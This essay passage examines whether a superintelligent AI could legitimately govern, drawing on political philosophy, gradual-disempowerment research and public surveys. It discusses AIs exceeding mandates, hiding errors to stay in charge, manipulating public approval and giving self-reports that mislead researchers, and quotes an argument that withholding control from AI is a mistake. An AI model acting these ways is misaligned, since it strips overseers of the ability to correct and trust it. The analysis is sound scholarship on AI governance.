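Rost finds the same distinction in an American court case. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a commercial program that scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend. The court required warnings about the program's limits and held that the score could inform a sentence but not determine it. Later research found COMPAS no more accurate than untrained volunteers, but even a perfectly accurate program would not have settled how long anyone should spend in prison.

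Estlund thinks authority needs a justification that every reasonable point of view could accept. Rule by the educated fails this test, because people can reasonably suspect that the educated share some bias that outweighs their knowledge. A superintelligence might do better, because doubting its skill would no longer be reasonable if it had cured cancers and predicted harvests correctly for years. But people could still reasonably dispute how it divided the benefits, even if they agreed on every fact. Estlund's objection depends partly on human failings, but much of it would still apply to an AI without those failings.

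One of Estlund's own examples suggests a reply. After a plane crash, a flight attendant orders a passenger to help the injured. He never agreed to obey her, but refusing would be wrong, and Estlund thinks this is enough to put him under her authority. If refusing an AI's orders would condemn thousands of children to death, people might be under its authority in the same way.

This works best for a short emergency when nobody has time to discuss what to do. A country with a superintelligent adviser could save many of the same children by taking its advice. Ignoring the advice would be wrong, but a duty to take good advice is much smaller than a duty to permanently give up the power to refuse it.

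### Guardians who really do know best

Plato wanted a trained class of guardians to rule because they would know what was good for the city. The political scientist Robert Dahl gave the standard modern reply in *Democracy and Its Critics* (1989). He argued that guardians would have to know what is good for people, know how to bring it about, and want to do so more than they want to enrich themselves. Dahl thought no group had ever shown that it met these requirements.

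Dahl's reply relies heavily on what human guardians are like. The AI imagined here has good aims and knows how to achieve them, so much of the reply fails, and a superintelligence would weaken it more than any other objection. Rost concludes that the deeper case against guardianship would then have to succeed without that support.

Some of Dahl's other points would still apply to a superintelligent AI, including one about risk. Suppose one vaccination plan is certain to save 900 lives, and another has an even chance of saving 2,000 or none. The risky plan saves 1,000 on average, but a sensible person could still prefer the certain one. Even an AI that knew the odds exactly could not work out from them how much risk people ought to accept on behalf of their children. Dahl also stressed that people ruled by guardians, unlike a doctor's patients, have given up the power to dismiss those they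 rely on. He had written an earlier book on the control of nuclear weapons, an area where he thought Americans had slipped into something close to guardianship without choosing it. In *AI 2040*, those weapons are among the first things people put under an AI's control.

Dahl believed, as Mill did, that people become responsible adults partly by governing themselves. A supporter of AI rule can answer that few people learn much from voting every four years, and that an AI could leave them schools, clubs and town councils to run. That is a reasonable answer, but leaving people more important decisions would mean the AI ruled them less.

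### Treating people as equals

Thomas Christiano argues in *The Constitution of Equality* (2008) that institutions must treat people as equals in a way that those people can see. Everyone's judgement is biased towards their own interests and limited by their own experience, even when they try to be fair. If one group ruled, everybody else would have good reason to suspect that their interests came second. With an equal vote, each person can see that her judgement counts as much as anyone's.

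An aligned AI would belong to no class or tribe, so people would have less reason to suspect it of bias. It could also publish death rates and incomes for every group so that people could check some of its results. Its supporters can argue that an AI would not insult people as aristocrats do by ranking them lower, because no human being would rank above another and a poor farmer would have as much political power as a billionaire.

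That argument leaves out the people behind the AI. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) observes that when an AI's built-in values coerce its users, the AI is only the means, and the potential coercers are the people who decided how to align it. If a company's staff chose the principles by which an AI divides a health budget, they have had far more influence over the farmer's life than he has had over theirs. The paper adds that whether such values coerce anyone depends on the circumstances. People who dislike one chatbot's values can often switch to another, but a patient has no such choice about a government's hospital budget.

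In *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, a reply to Alexander, the writer Jack Despain Zhou (2026) objects to any final settlement, however fair its terms. Zhou argues that people's wills conflict too deeply for any single power to reconcile them, so a permanent peace means permanent losers, who are right to reject it. Elections also produce losers, but they can organise, persuade their neighbours and win next time. An AI could change its policies too, and it might listen to the losers more patiently than most governments do, but they would win only if the AI decided that they should.

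### A benevolent master

Philip Pettit's objection would apply even if the AI treated everyone perfectly. In *Republicanism* (1997) he discusses slaves whose master is kind and leaves them alone. They may live much as they please, but only because he lets them, and they have reason to keep him in a good mood. Pettit calls this domination. A person is dominated if somebody has the power to interfere with her at will and she has no control over that power, even if it is never used. A state avoids dominating its citizens only if they share control over it equally.

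This objection applies even if the master is kind, so it also applies to an AI with good aims. Greater ability makes the problem worse because the AI would be harder to control.

Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, two critics of Pettit, think that freedom depends on how likely interference is. Even a slave with a kind master is unsafe, because a human master may change his mind, fall ill or leave the slave to a crueller heir. If people could prove that an AI's aims would never change, this part of the complaint would no longer apply. But many people would still mind being unable to change the arrangement, just as an adult might mind living under a loving parent's permanent control.

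A more practical reply is that many poor people already live under somebody's power. Examples are a woman who needs her husband's permission to see a doctor, a tenant whose landlord can evict him, and a villager who has to bribe a clerk. An AI that guaranteed everyone food and medical care would free many people from such masters. Pettit could answer that a legal right to food, enforced by courts, would free them without giving them a new master. That is the better arrangement where a government can provide it. But for people whose governments have failed to do so for generations, exchanging several cruel masters for a single kind one might be an improvement, and it would be hard to tell them they were wrong to accept.

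Thomas Simpson has argued that nobody can be free of domination in Pettit's sense, because enough citizens acting together could always overpower a minority. That may be true, but an oppressive majority needs many people to cooperate, including soldiers and clerks, and each of them can refuse. An AI that ran the army and government offices would not need anyone's cooperation.

### When rulers no longer need the ruled

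Losing that need might change how governments behave. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that people could gradually lose influence over the economy, culture and the state without any AI seizing power. A longer version, *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), explains how people could lose influence over the state.

Governments serve their citizens partly because citizens vote and partly because governments need them to work, pay taxes, staff offices and fight. A government that needs skilled workers has a reason to build schools. A ruler who needs soldiers cannot do too much harm to the people they come from, because the army might overthrow him or stand aside while somebody else does.

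AI could weaken all these reasons. If AI systems did most of the work, most tax revenue would come from them. Automated weapons and police would not refuse orders the way human soldiers sometimes do, and a state with good enough surveillance could stop protests before they began. Ministers might rely on AI to recommend laws, draft them and even interpret existing ones. Voters and politicians would keep their formal powers, but those powers would affect less and less of what the state did.

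According to *Gradual Disempowerment*, such a state might look efficient and even benevolent, with less crime and corruption and better public services. Someone who judged it only by results would see steady improvement, even as citizens lost the power to insist on it. If the state later began to neglect them, they could do little to stop it.

The paper compares this with rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue and so depend less on taxes. The comparison supports only part of its argument. Qatar and Saudi Arabia pay for their citizens' schools and hospitals although those citizens have little political power, so rulers sometimes look after people they don't much need. Migrant workers in the same countries have often fared far worse. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that good institutions can outlast some of the dependence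 that helped create them, though Norway's government still needs human officials, police and soldiers.

*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) models this worry mathematically. An AI's gains from trading with humans fall to zero as it stops depending on them. Institutions can then protect people only while the AI's remaining dependence, plus what it would lose in a conflict, exceeds the share of resources that humans need. Suppose humans need 2 per cent of economic output, and the AI would lose 1.5 per cent by doing without them and another 1 per cent in a conflict. It would then do better to leave them their share. If machines replace most of the remaining workers and the first loss falls to 0.3 per cent, the total falls to 1.3 per cent, and the AI would gain by taking what humans have, even though their needs haven't grown.

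This calculation applies to an AI that wants those resources for itself. An AI that cared about people would leave them their share, or give them more, without needing anything in return. Laws could also protect people who had lost all leverage if something still enforced those laws, but people would then depend on the enforcer's aims.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a response to the paper, makes a similar point more forcefully. It objects that the paper treats handing decisions to AI as bad in itself, when humans are selfish, closed-minded and incompetent and an aligned AI could be much better. It concludes that refusing to hand over control could be "a grave mistake". If the AI really is aligned, this is a good reply to the argument from dependence, but it doesn't answer Pettit's objection. People who rely only on the AI's good aims would have no protection if they had misjudged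 those aims, whereas an ordinary government has to look after its workers to some extent even if it doesn't care about them.

In a comment on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, one of its co-authors claims that people could lose out even if each had a fully aligned AI to represent them. Suppose several local governments are in an arms race and each has an AI diplomat. The diplomats might negotiate an end to it, or they might use their greater skill to make binding threats that rule out any settlement. The co-author is unsure which is more likely. A single AI in charge of all the governments could end the arms race, so the example gives some support to central control, though that would bring all the dangers of concentrated power.

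The philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026) objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that scenarios like this one include feedback that makes matters worse but none that slows the process down, so society slides into disaster almost without opposition. He expects conflict, based on history and psychology. People who feel that someone is taking away a freedom often try to get it back, while others may grow attached to AI systems and defend them. He expects different countries to take different paths, some of them violent.

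This is a fair criticism of the early stages, when strikes and protests can still hurt a government. It is weaker for the later stages, because strikes put little pressure on a state that can do without the strikers' work. Jedlička himself allows that a government might suppress an uprising and come out stronger, and that events could follow the gradual path for a long time before any revolt.

### Six tests for an AI in government

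Strict limits might make an AI's authority easier to accept. Rost imagines a superintelligence with one defined job, such as monitoring a treaty. Human governments keep all other powers, can suspend or replace the AI, and must renew its mandate at regular intervals. He assumes the AI is at least trying to do its job. He applies six tests, drawn mostly from political theory, and holds that the proposal should be rejected if it fails any one of them.

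| Test | What it requires | Result for an AI far abler than its overseers |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Citizens can follow and assess the reasons for its decisions | Fails, and existing theory offers no remedy |
| Accountability | It explains itself, answers to somebody and faces penalties | Weak, but better technology might help |
| Corrigibility | People can correct it or shut it down | Unsolved, and depends on technical research |
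| Non-domination | People can contest and control what it does | Fails, and existing theory offers no remedy |
| Subsidiarity | It decides only what lower levels of government can't | Fails, but better design might help |
| Resilience | The country can cope if it breaks down | Fails, but better design might help |

He first tries the tests on human institutions. Central bankers know much more about money than most legislators, yet central banks do fairly well on accountability. They publish minutes, their governors testify before parliament, and politicians choose the next governor. Each check can make up for another. If a bank's reasoning is hard to follow, parliament can still question the governor and politicians can still appoint somebody else.

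Rost thinks these checks would stop being independent if the gap in ability between the AI and humans became too wide. Citizens have to understand an authority's reasons to accept them, overseers have to evaluate its work to hold it to account, and people have to recognise a bad decision to contest it. All three checks depend on people being able to judge the authority's decisions without its help. Suppose each check misses one serious mistake in five. If they fail independently, all three miss the same mistake only once in 125 times. But if they all fail on the same fifth of mistakes, because humans can't understand what the AI has done, a serious mistake is 25 times as likely to get past all three, even though the country's constitution still contains the same safeguards.

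He thinks legitimacy and non-domination need new theory. He classes accountability as a problem that better technology might solve, though he expects it to fail along with the other two and concedes that this classification may understate the problem.

The limits on the AI's job would also be hard to keep. Legislators who saw it do one job well might vote to give it another, and no single vote would look like a surrender of power. To save lives in a famine or a pandemic, it might exceed its mandate, and people would probably approve afterwards. Policy areas also overlap, so an AI responsible for child health could show that it needed a say over farming, water and schools. Rost compares the difficulty with ancient Rome, where the Senate could appoint a dictator for no more than six months. Cincinnatus, appointed in 458 BC, dealt with the crisis and resigned after sixteen days. A superintelligence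 might not face the pressure to resign that Roman dictators faced from the people around them, who expected them to go and could punish them for staying.

His conclusion about legitimacy depends on people being unable to follow the AI's reasoning even with complete access to it. If researchers only lack the tools to read it, they may develop them, and he accepts that his verdict would then change. An AI might also be able to justify a policy in ordinary terms even if nobody can follow the reasoning that produced it. Koster and colleagues did something similar on a small scale when they turned an AI's way of sharing a common pool into a simple rule that worked about as well. Nobody knows whether this could be done for a national health policy.

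An instrumentalist could object that an AI that outthinks everybody was bound to fail tests taken from democratic theory. Rost replies that the tests give mixed results for human institutions, and that a failure may reveal a gap in the theory as well as a fault in the AI. This reply shows that he hasn't rigged the tests against every unelected body, but it gives Arneson no reason to accept them. Arneson would care whether citizens can understand a decision only if that led to better decisions. He would still need some way to check that the results were good.

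### Lessons from administrative law

Legislatures have long given power to agencies that know more than they do and may drift from the purpose they were given. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (Caputo, 2025) draws on American administrative law, which governs such agencies. The paper is about using AI to regulate AI, but its lessons apply equally well to an AI that runs part of a welfare programme.

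American law requires Congress to give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow when it delegates power, and to be very explicit on major questions. A legislature could similarly let an AI divide money among clinics with instructions to prevent as many child deaths as possible without cutting any district's funding by more than a tenth. The legislature would still set the total budget and decide any change in who is entitled to care. Caputo suggests that some decisions, such as using autonomous AI in the military, should stay with humans or at least require a lot of human instruction and oversight.

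Judges who lack an agency's expertise can still check how it reached a decision. In 1983 the US Supreme Court overturned a decision to scrap a rule that new cars must have airbags or automatic seat belts. The agency doubted that the automatic belts would do much good, but it had not explained why it didn't require airbags instead, a gap the justices could see without being engineers. American courts also expect an agency to give its real reasons and reject justifications that it makes up afterwards. An AI that closed a clinic could likewise be required to give its reasons, show what evidence it had considered and explain why it had rejected the obvious alternatives.

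It may be hard to find out an AI's real reasons for a decision. When Anthropic's researchers questioned Claude Mythos 5 about the harm it might be doing, its answers were a poor guide to its behaviour. Caputo hopes that researchers will learn to read models' reasoning and inner workings well enough to give people a better guarantee than they have with human officials. This may eventually be an advantage of AI, since nobody can inspect a minister's thoughts to see why he cancelled a programme, but current methods are not good enough to rely on.

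Agencies must also announce many proposed rules and consider the public's comments before adopting them. Caputo thinks an AI should have to do the same, partly because people affected by a rule often know things that the experts don't. Villagers could explain that the road to the next clinic floods every spring. A superintelligence might already know about the road, but the villagers could still say how they weighed a longer journey against a better hospital. The AI would then have to answer them in public.

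Until 2024, American courts generally accepted an agency's reading of an unclear law if it was reasonable. The Supreme Court then ended this practice, and Caputo describes the ruling as a judgment that agencies had too much autonomy and too little oversight. Letting an AI interpret its own mandate would be more dangerous, because it could find a good argument for almost any extension. Some other body would therefore have to decide what the mandate meant.

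Delegation on these terms would avoid much of what Estlund, Dahl and Pettit object to. A legislature would grant the AI its power and could take it back. This arrangement would work best while judges and legislators could still understand the AI's decisions well enough to find fault with them, as they can with a central bank's. If the AI became too capable for that, they would need help from other AIs, whose aims they would also have to trust. Robodebt is a warning that procedural rules achieve little when nobody enforces them.

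These rules would also lead to deaths whenever a legislature wrongly rejected one of the AI's plans. An instrumentalist would count those deaths as a reason to loosen the rules, and would sometimes be right. The AI could publish its estimate of how many deaths each rejection had caused. Voters could then decide whether to widen its powers, and could narrow them again if they regretted it.

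## What the public says about AI making these decisions

In a recent international survey, more than a third of respondents thought an AI could make better decisions for them than their elected representatives, but fewer than one in 25 wanted an AI to make their community's decisions. These answers are consistent, because someone can think an AI is competent to govern without thinking it has the right to. Some other surveys have found majorities in favor of AI in government and others have found majorities against it, largely because they asked different questions.

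### Algorithms in parliament

The finding that journalists quote most often comes from a 2021 survey by IE University in Spain, which asked 2,769 people in 11 countries how they would feel about giving some of their national MPs' seats to an algorithm. The university's *1 in 2 Europeans want to replace national MPs with robots* reports that about 51 per cent of the Europeans were in favour. Support reached 66 per cent in Spain and 75 per cent in China. Protothema's *Most Europeans want MPs to be replaced by algorithms, survey shows* (2021) reports that 69 per cent of people in Britain opposed the idea, as did 56 per cent in the Netherlands and 54 per cent in Germany.

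The headline went further than the question, which would have left some human members in place. The question also combined two proposals, so people who only wanted fewer politicians had a reason to say yes. If the researchers divided the sample evenly, they surveyed about 250 people per country, which gives a margin of error of roughly six points. With that margin, the German result is too close to half to show a majority either way.

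Two years earlier, the same research centre had asked people in eight European countries about letting an AI make important decisions on running their country. One in four were in favour, according to IE University's *One in four Europeans favor artificial intelligence making policy decisions over politicians* (2019). The two questions are too different to show whether support grew during the pandemic, when much of life moved online.

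### Better decisions, but not the right to make them

The Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, regularly surveys about a thousand people from some 70 countries about AI in a series called Global Dialogues. Its *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)* reports that in August 2025, 38 per cent agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their elected representatives. In the ninth and most recent round, with 1,103 participants, the figure was 36.6 per cent.

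The Collective Intelligence Project's *2025 Global Dialogues Index* reports that 58 per cent of respondents trust AI chatbots more than their elected representatives. Tech and Social Cohesion's *More people trust chatbots than elected leaders* gives the same figure from the fourth round of the survey, but puts the share who think AI would make better decisions for them at nearly 38 per cent. Many people evidently trust a chatbot more than a politician without thinking it would make better decisions for them. The Project's annual review, *Democracy and AI* (2025), gives 58 per cent for the question about decisions, which is probably a mistake.

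The ninth round also included questions about what people would let AI do in their community. The first three rows below are answers to a single question about how they would most like their community to make decisions.

| Arrangement | Share in favour |
|---|---|
| An AI helps them understand the issues, and they decide | 49.7% |
| A human decides on their behalf | 8.4% |
| An AI decides on their behalf | 3.7% |
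| An AI represents their arguments | 26.6% |
| Common ground found by an AI becomes the basis for new rules | 13.5% |
| An AI attends a meeting in their place | 9.5% |

Few people chose AI, partly because they dislike anyone deciding for others. Few chose a human decision-maker either, although most councils and parliaments have people decide for others.

The survey also came close to testing the authority premise on its own, because participants had to suppose that AI decides more accurately than humans do. Even then, 65.8 per cent said it should never decide the rules everyone lives under, and 70.6 per cent said it should never set a criminal sentence. Participants widely endorsed the explanation that humans should decide because "we humans are the ones affected". In 2025, though, 28 per cent agreed that an AI should override established rules or authorities if it calculates a better outcome.

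The Collective Intelligence Project says the dialogues are not a nationally representative poll. It recruits through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and 67 per cent of participants in the ninth round were under 35. Participants also need reliable internet access, so the survey can include few very poor people, who would have the most to gain or lose.

A more representative American survey found similar resistance. In June 2025, Pew Research Center asked 5,023 adults how big a role AI should play in various areas. For decisions about how to govern the country, 4 per cent wanted a big role, 23 per cent a small one and 60 per cent none (*How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society*, 2025). Most did want AI to help develop medicines and search for fraud in benefit claims.

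### Polls on superintelligence

Polling on superintelligence is mostly about whether companies should build it. In a survey of 2,000 American adults in autumn 2025, the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, found that just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause on development until developers prove it safe. Verasight, a polling company, got a similar result from 1,509 American adults that summer. Verasight told respondents that "some experts" had proposed a temporary pause on AI that can outperform humans at most tasks, until stronger regulations are in place. *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* reports that 67 per cent were in favour and 16 per cent against. Verasight didn't tell respondents that other experts oppose a pause, or what disadvantages a delay might have.

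Support for a ban on more powerful AI systems can depend heavily on the alternative offered, so an advocate could quote very different figures for it. The AI Policy Institute, which also favours stronger safeguards, surveyed 1,007 likely American voters on 10 and 11 June 2026 (*AI Safety Majority Report*, 2026). Only 21 per cent chose a ban over mandatory safety standards. But 63 per cent chose a temporary ban when the alternative was no regulation (AI Policy Institute, *The AI Safety Majority*).

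The newest large poll is from AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and a research centre at the University of Chicago, which interviewed 2,140 American adults from 24 to 28 September 2026. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64 per cent think AI is developing too quickly in the United States and 8 per cent too slowly. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports almost the same result from a February survey, in which 63 per cent answered "too quickly". In the AP-NORC poll, 76 per cent of Democrats thought so, compared with 54 per cent of Republicans. But similar shares of both parties wanted the government to make keeping AI under human control a priority, and about eight in ten adults overall called this extremely or very important.

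This is strong evidence that Americans would oppose a permanent handover today. It is weaker evidence that they would oppose delegation, which keeps the AI under human control. People who want slower development could also support a later handover, since the *AI 2040* plan includes both.

### Whether distrust of government helps AI

People might want an AI in charge because they no longer trust politicians. The OECD's *Drivers of trust over time* (2026) found that 40 per cent of people surveyed in 33 mostly rich countries in 2025 had high or moderately high trust in their national government, while 43 per cent had little or none. Trust exceeded 50 per cent in only eight countries. The Partnership for Public Service's *How trust in the U.S. government compares with democracies* gives the American figure as 27 per cent in a slightly later survey with the same wording, compared with 62 per cent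 in Switzerland and 57 per cent in Norway.

But people in countries with low trust in government aren't consistently keener on AI. The OECD also asked people how confident they were that government agencies using AI would achieve six things, including lower costs, fair treatment and human oversight of critical decisions. On average, 35 per cent were not confident about any of the six. OECD's *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* (2026) reports that this share was above 40 per cent in Norway and Iceland, where most people trust the government, and also in Britain and Latvia, where most don't. People in Switzerland and South Korea, where trust is also high, were among the most optimistic. In the IE University results, people in Spain had favoured algorithms in parliament and people in Britain had firmly rejected them, although less than half of people in each country trusted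 the government in 2025.

Among individuals, the link is clearer and runs the other way, with people who trust their government tending to be more optimistic about its use of AI. Sceptics made up 42 per cent of people with less education and 28 per cent of the highly educated. People who feel at risk of discrimination were also more sceptical than average. This is a problem for the argument from the human record, because people institutions have served badly seem to expect less from AI in government rather than more.

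The OECD, however, asked about AI used by government agencies. Someone who thinks their welfare office is unfair has good reason to expect it to use AI unfairly, but might still prefer an AI that replaced the office. A better test would be to ask the same people in many countries how much they trust their government and whether they would rather have an AI. The Global Dialogues include both questions but are not designed to give accurate results for individual countries.

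Zarinah Agnew, research director of the Collective Intelligence Project, reports that 56.6 per cent of participants trusted AI chatbots but only 34.6 per cent trusted AI companies. Anyone who let a chatbot decide would also be relying on the company that trained it.

### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

How people respond to an algorithm's advice may be more informative than what they tell pollsters. In 2015 Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey published experiments in which people made forecasts, such as predicting from applications how well business students would do. Participants chose whether to tie a bonus to a human's forecasts, usually their own, or to a statistical model's. Those who had seen the model make forecasts, and therefore mistakes, were less likely to choose it than those who had not, even when they had also seen it outperform the human. The researchers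 called this algorithm aversion.

Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore found the opposite in 2019. Their participants made an estimate, such as a person's weight from a photograph, then saw advice and could revise their answer. Everyone saw the same advice, but the researchers told some participants that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people. On average, participants moved their estimates 45 per cent of the way towards the advice when told it came from an algorithm, and 30 per cent when told it came from people. Logg and her colleagues called this algorithm appreciation.

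The findings on "algorithm aversion" and "algorithm appreciation" conflict less than their names suggest. Logg's participants had not seen the algorithm fail, and most were comparing its judgement with that of strangers. Their preference for the algorithm weakened when the alternative was their own judgement. National security professionals, who forecast for a living, gave the algorithm less weight than ordinary participants did and were less accurate as a result.

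Later studies found that the kind of decision matters too. Noah Castelo and colleagues showed in 2019 that people trust algorithms less with tasks that seem subjective. In 2025 Xin Qin, Jackson Lu and colleagues pooled 163 studies and concluded that people prefer AI when they think it more capable than humans and don't think the decision needs to be tailored to the individual. Knowledge of AI also matters. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023) describes an experiment in which 9,000 adults in nine countries identified aircraft with advice from either a human analyst or an AI. People who knew least about AI were slightly averse to its advice, those who knew a little relied on it too much, and those who knew most were more balanced.

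On this evidence, people would probably accept an AI that forecasts harvests more readily than one that decides whether a particular family deserves help. If people judge an algorithm more harshly than a human for the same mistake, one visible error could turn them against a system that saves many lives. That harsher judgment would also give an AI with the goal of staying in charge a reason to hide its errors.

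Dietvorst and his colleagues later found that letting people adjust the algorithm's forecasts reduced the aversion. In one experiment, 47 per cent of participants chose to use an algorithm they could not change, compared with about 70 per cent when they could alter each forecast slightly. The share was nearly the same whether they could move a forecast by ten percentile points or only two. People may therefore feel in control when they have very little power over the result. A government could win support for an AI by keeping a human committee that almost never changes its decisions.

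### An AI that advises and an AI that decides

In *Artificial Intelligence for EU Decision-Making*, Starke and Lünich (2020) tested how much it matters who makes the final decision. In April 2019 they showed 572 members of a German online panel a short text about the European Union's annual budget. One group read that EU politicians decide how to divide the money, another that an AI decides alone, and a third that an AI makes suggestions and politicians decide. All three groups saw the same pie chart of spending.

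Participants rated an AI deciding alone as less fair and appropriate than either the existing process or an AI that only advised. They were also less willing to accept its budget, by about a third of a point on a five-point scale, although the budget was identical. When the AI only advised, they found the process as fair as the existing one and accepted the result just as readily, but they thought it left citizens with less say. The differences were fairly small, and their sizes may not hold for Europeans in general because the participants were unpaid volunteers, 59 per cent of whom had higher education.

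Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray reported a similar preference in 2018, based on nine studies of life-and-death decisions in driving, law, medicine and war. People objected to machines deciding even when the outcomes were good, and objected less when the machine only advised a human. *Is it ok for politicians to use AI*, a survey article on Britain and Japan, found people open to members of parliament using AI as a tool but strongly opposed to handing decisions over to it. These results suggest that good outcomes alone would not be enough to make most people accept an AI's authority.

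### Acceptance and consent

Nobody has seen a superintelligence, so survey respondents may picture a chatbot, a film villain or a more capable benefits office, and the questions seldom specify which. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI* warns that results depend heavily on question framing, sampling and timing. Only 40 per cent of people in the OECD's surveys said they understood AI well enough to explain it to someone else. Opinion might change a great deal, in either direction, if an AI had run a neighbouring country well for ten years.

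Even a stable majority in favour would fall well short of informed consent, which requires that people know what will be done, have been told the risks and can refuse, as a patient can before an operation. Someone who tells a pollster that AI would make better decisions has not agreed to any particular decision, and cannot consent for people who said no.

Approval can also depend on how a decision is presented. *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, 2026) describes a randomised experiment in which all 181 participants faced decisions that went against their stated preferences. An AI interviewer had collected people's personal experiences of the policy issues, and a display showed those experiences alongside predicted support for each policy. Participants who explored the display saw the decisions as more legitimate and understood other people's views better. This is a promising use of AI in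 a democracy, because people accept losing more easily when they understand the winners. But a superintelligence could also win acceptance for a bad decision by choosing the most moving stories, and a survey taken afterwards would show the same rise in approval.

Public opinion still matters to a handover, because a government that went ahead against the wishes of most people would have to force or deceive them. A referendum with a full public debate would be better evidence of consent than any poll. Voters who had only delegated power could reverse their decision in another referendum after five years, but a permanent handover would also bind children who had no vote.
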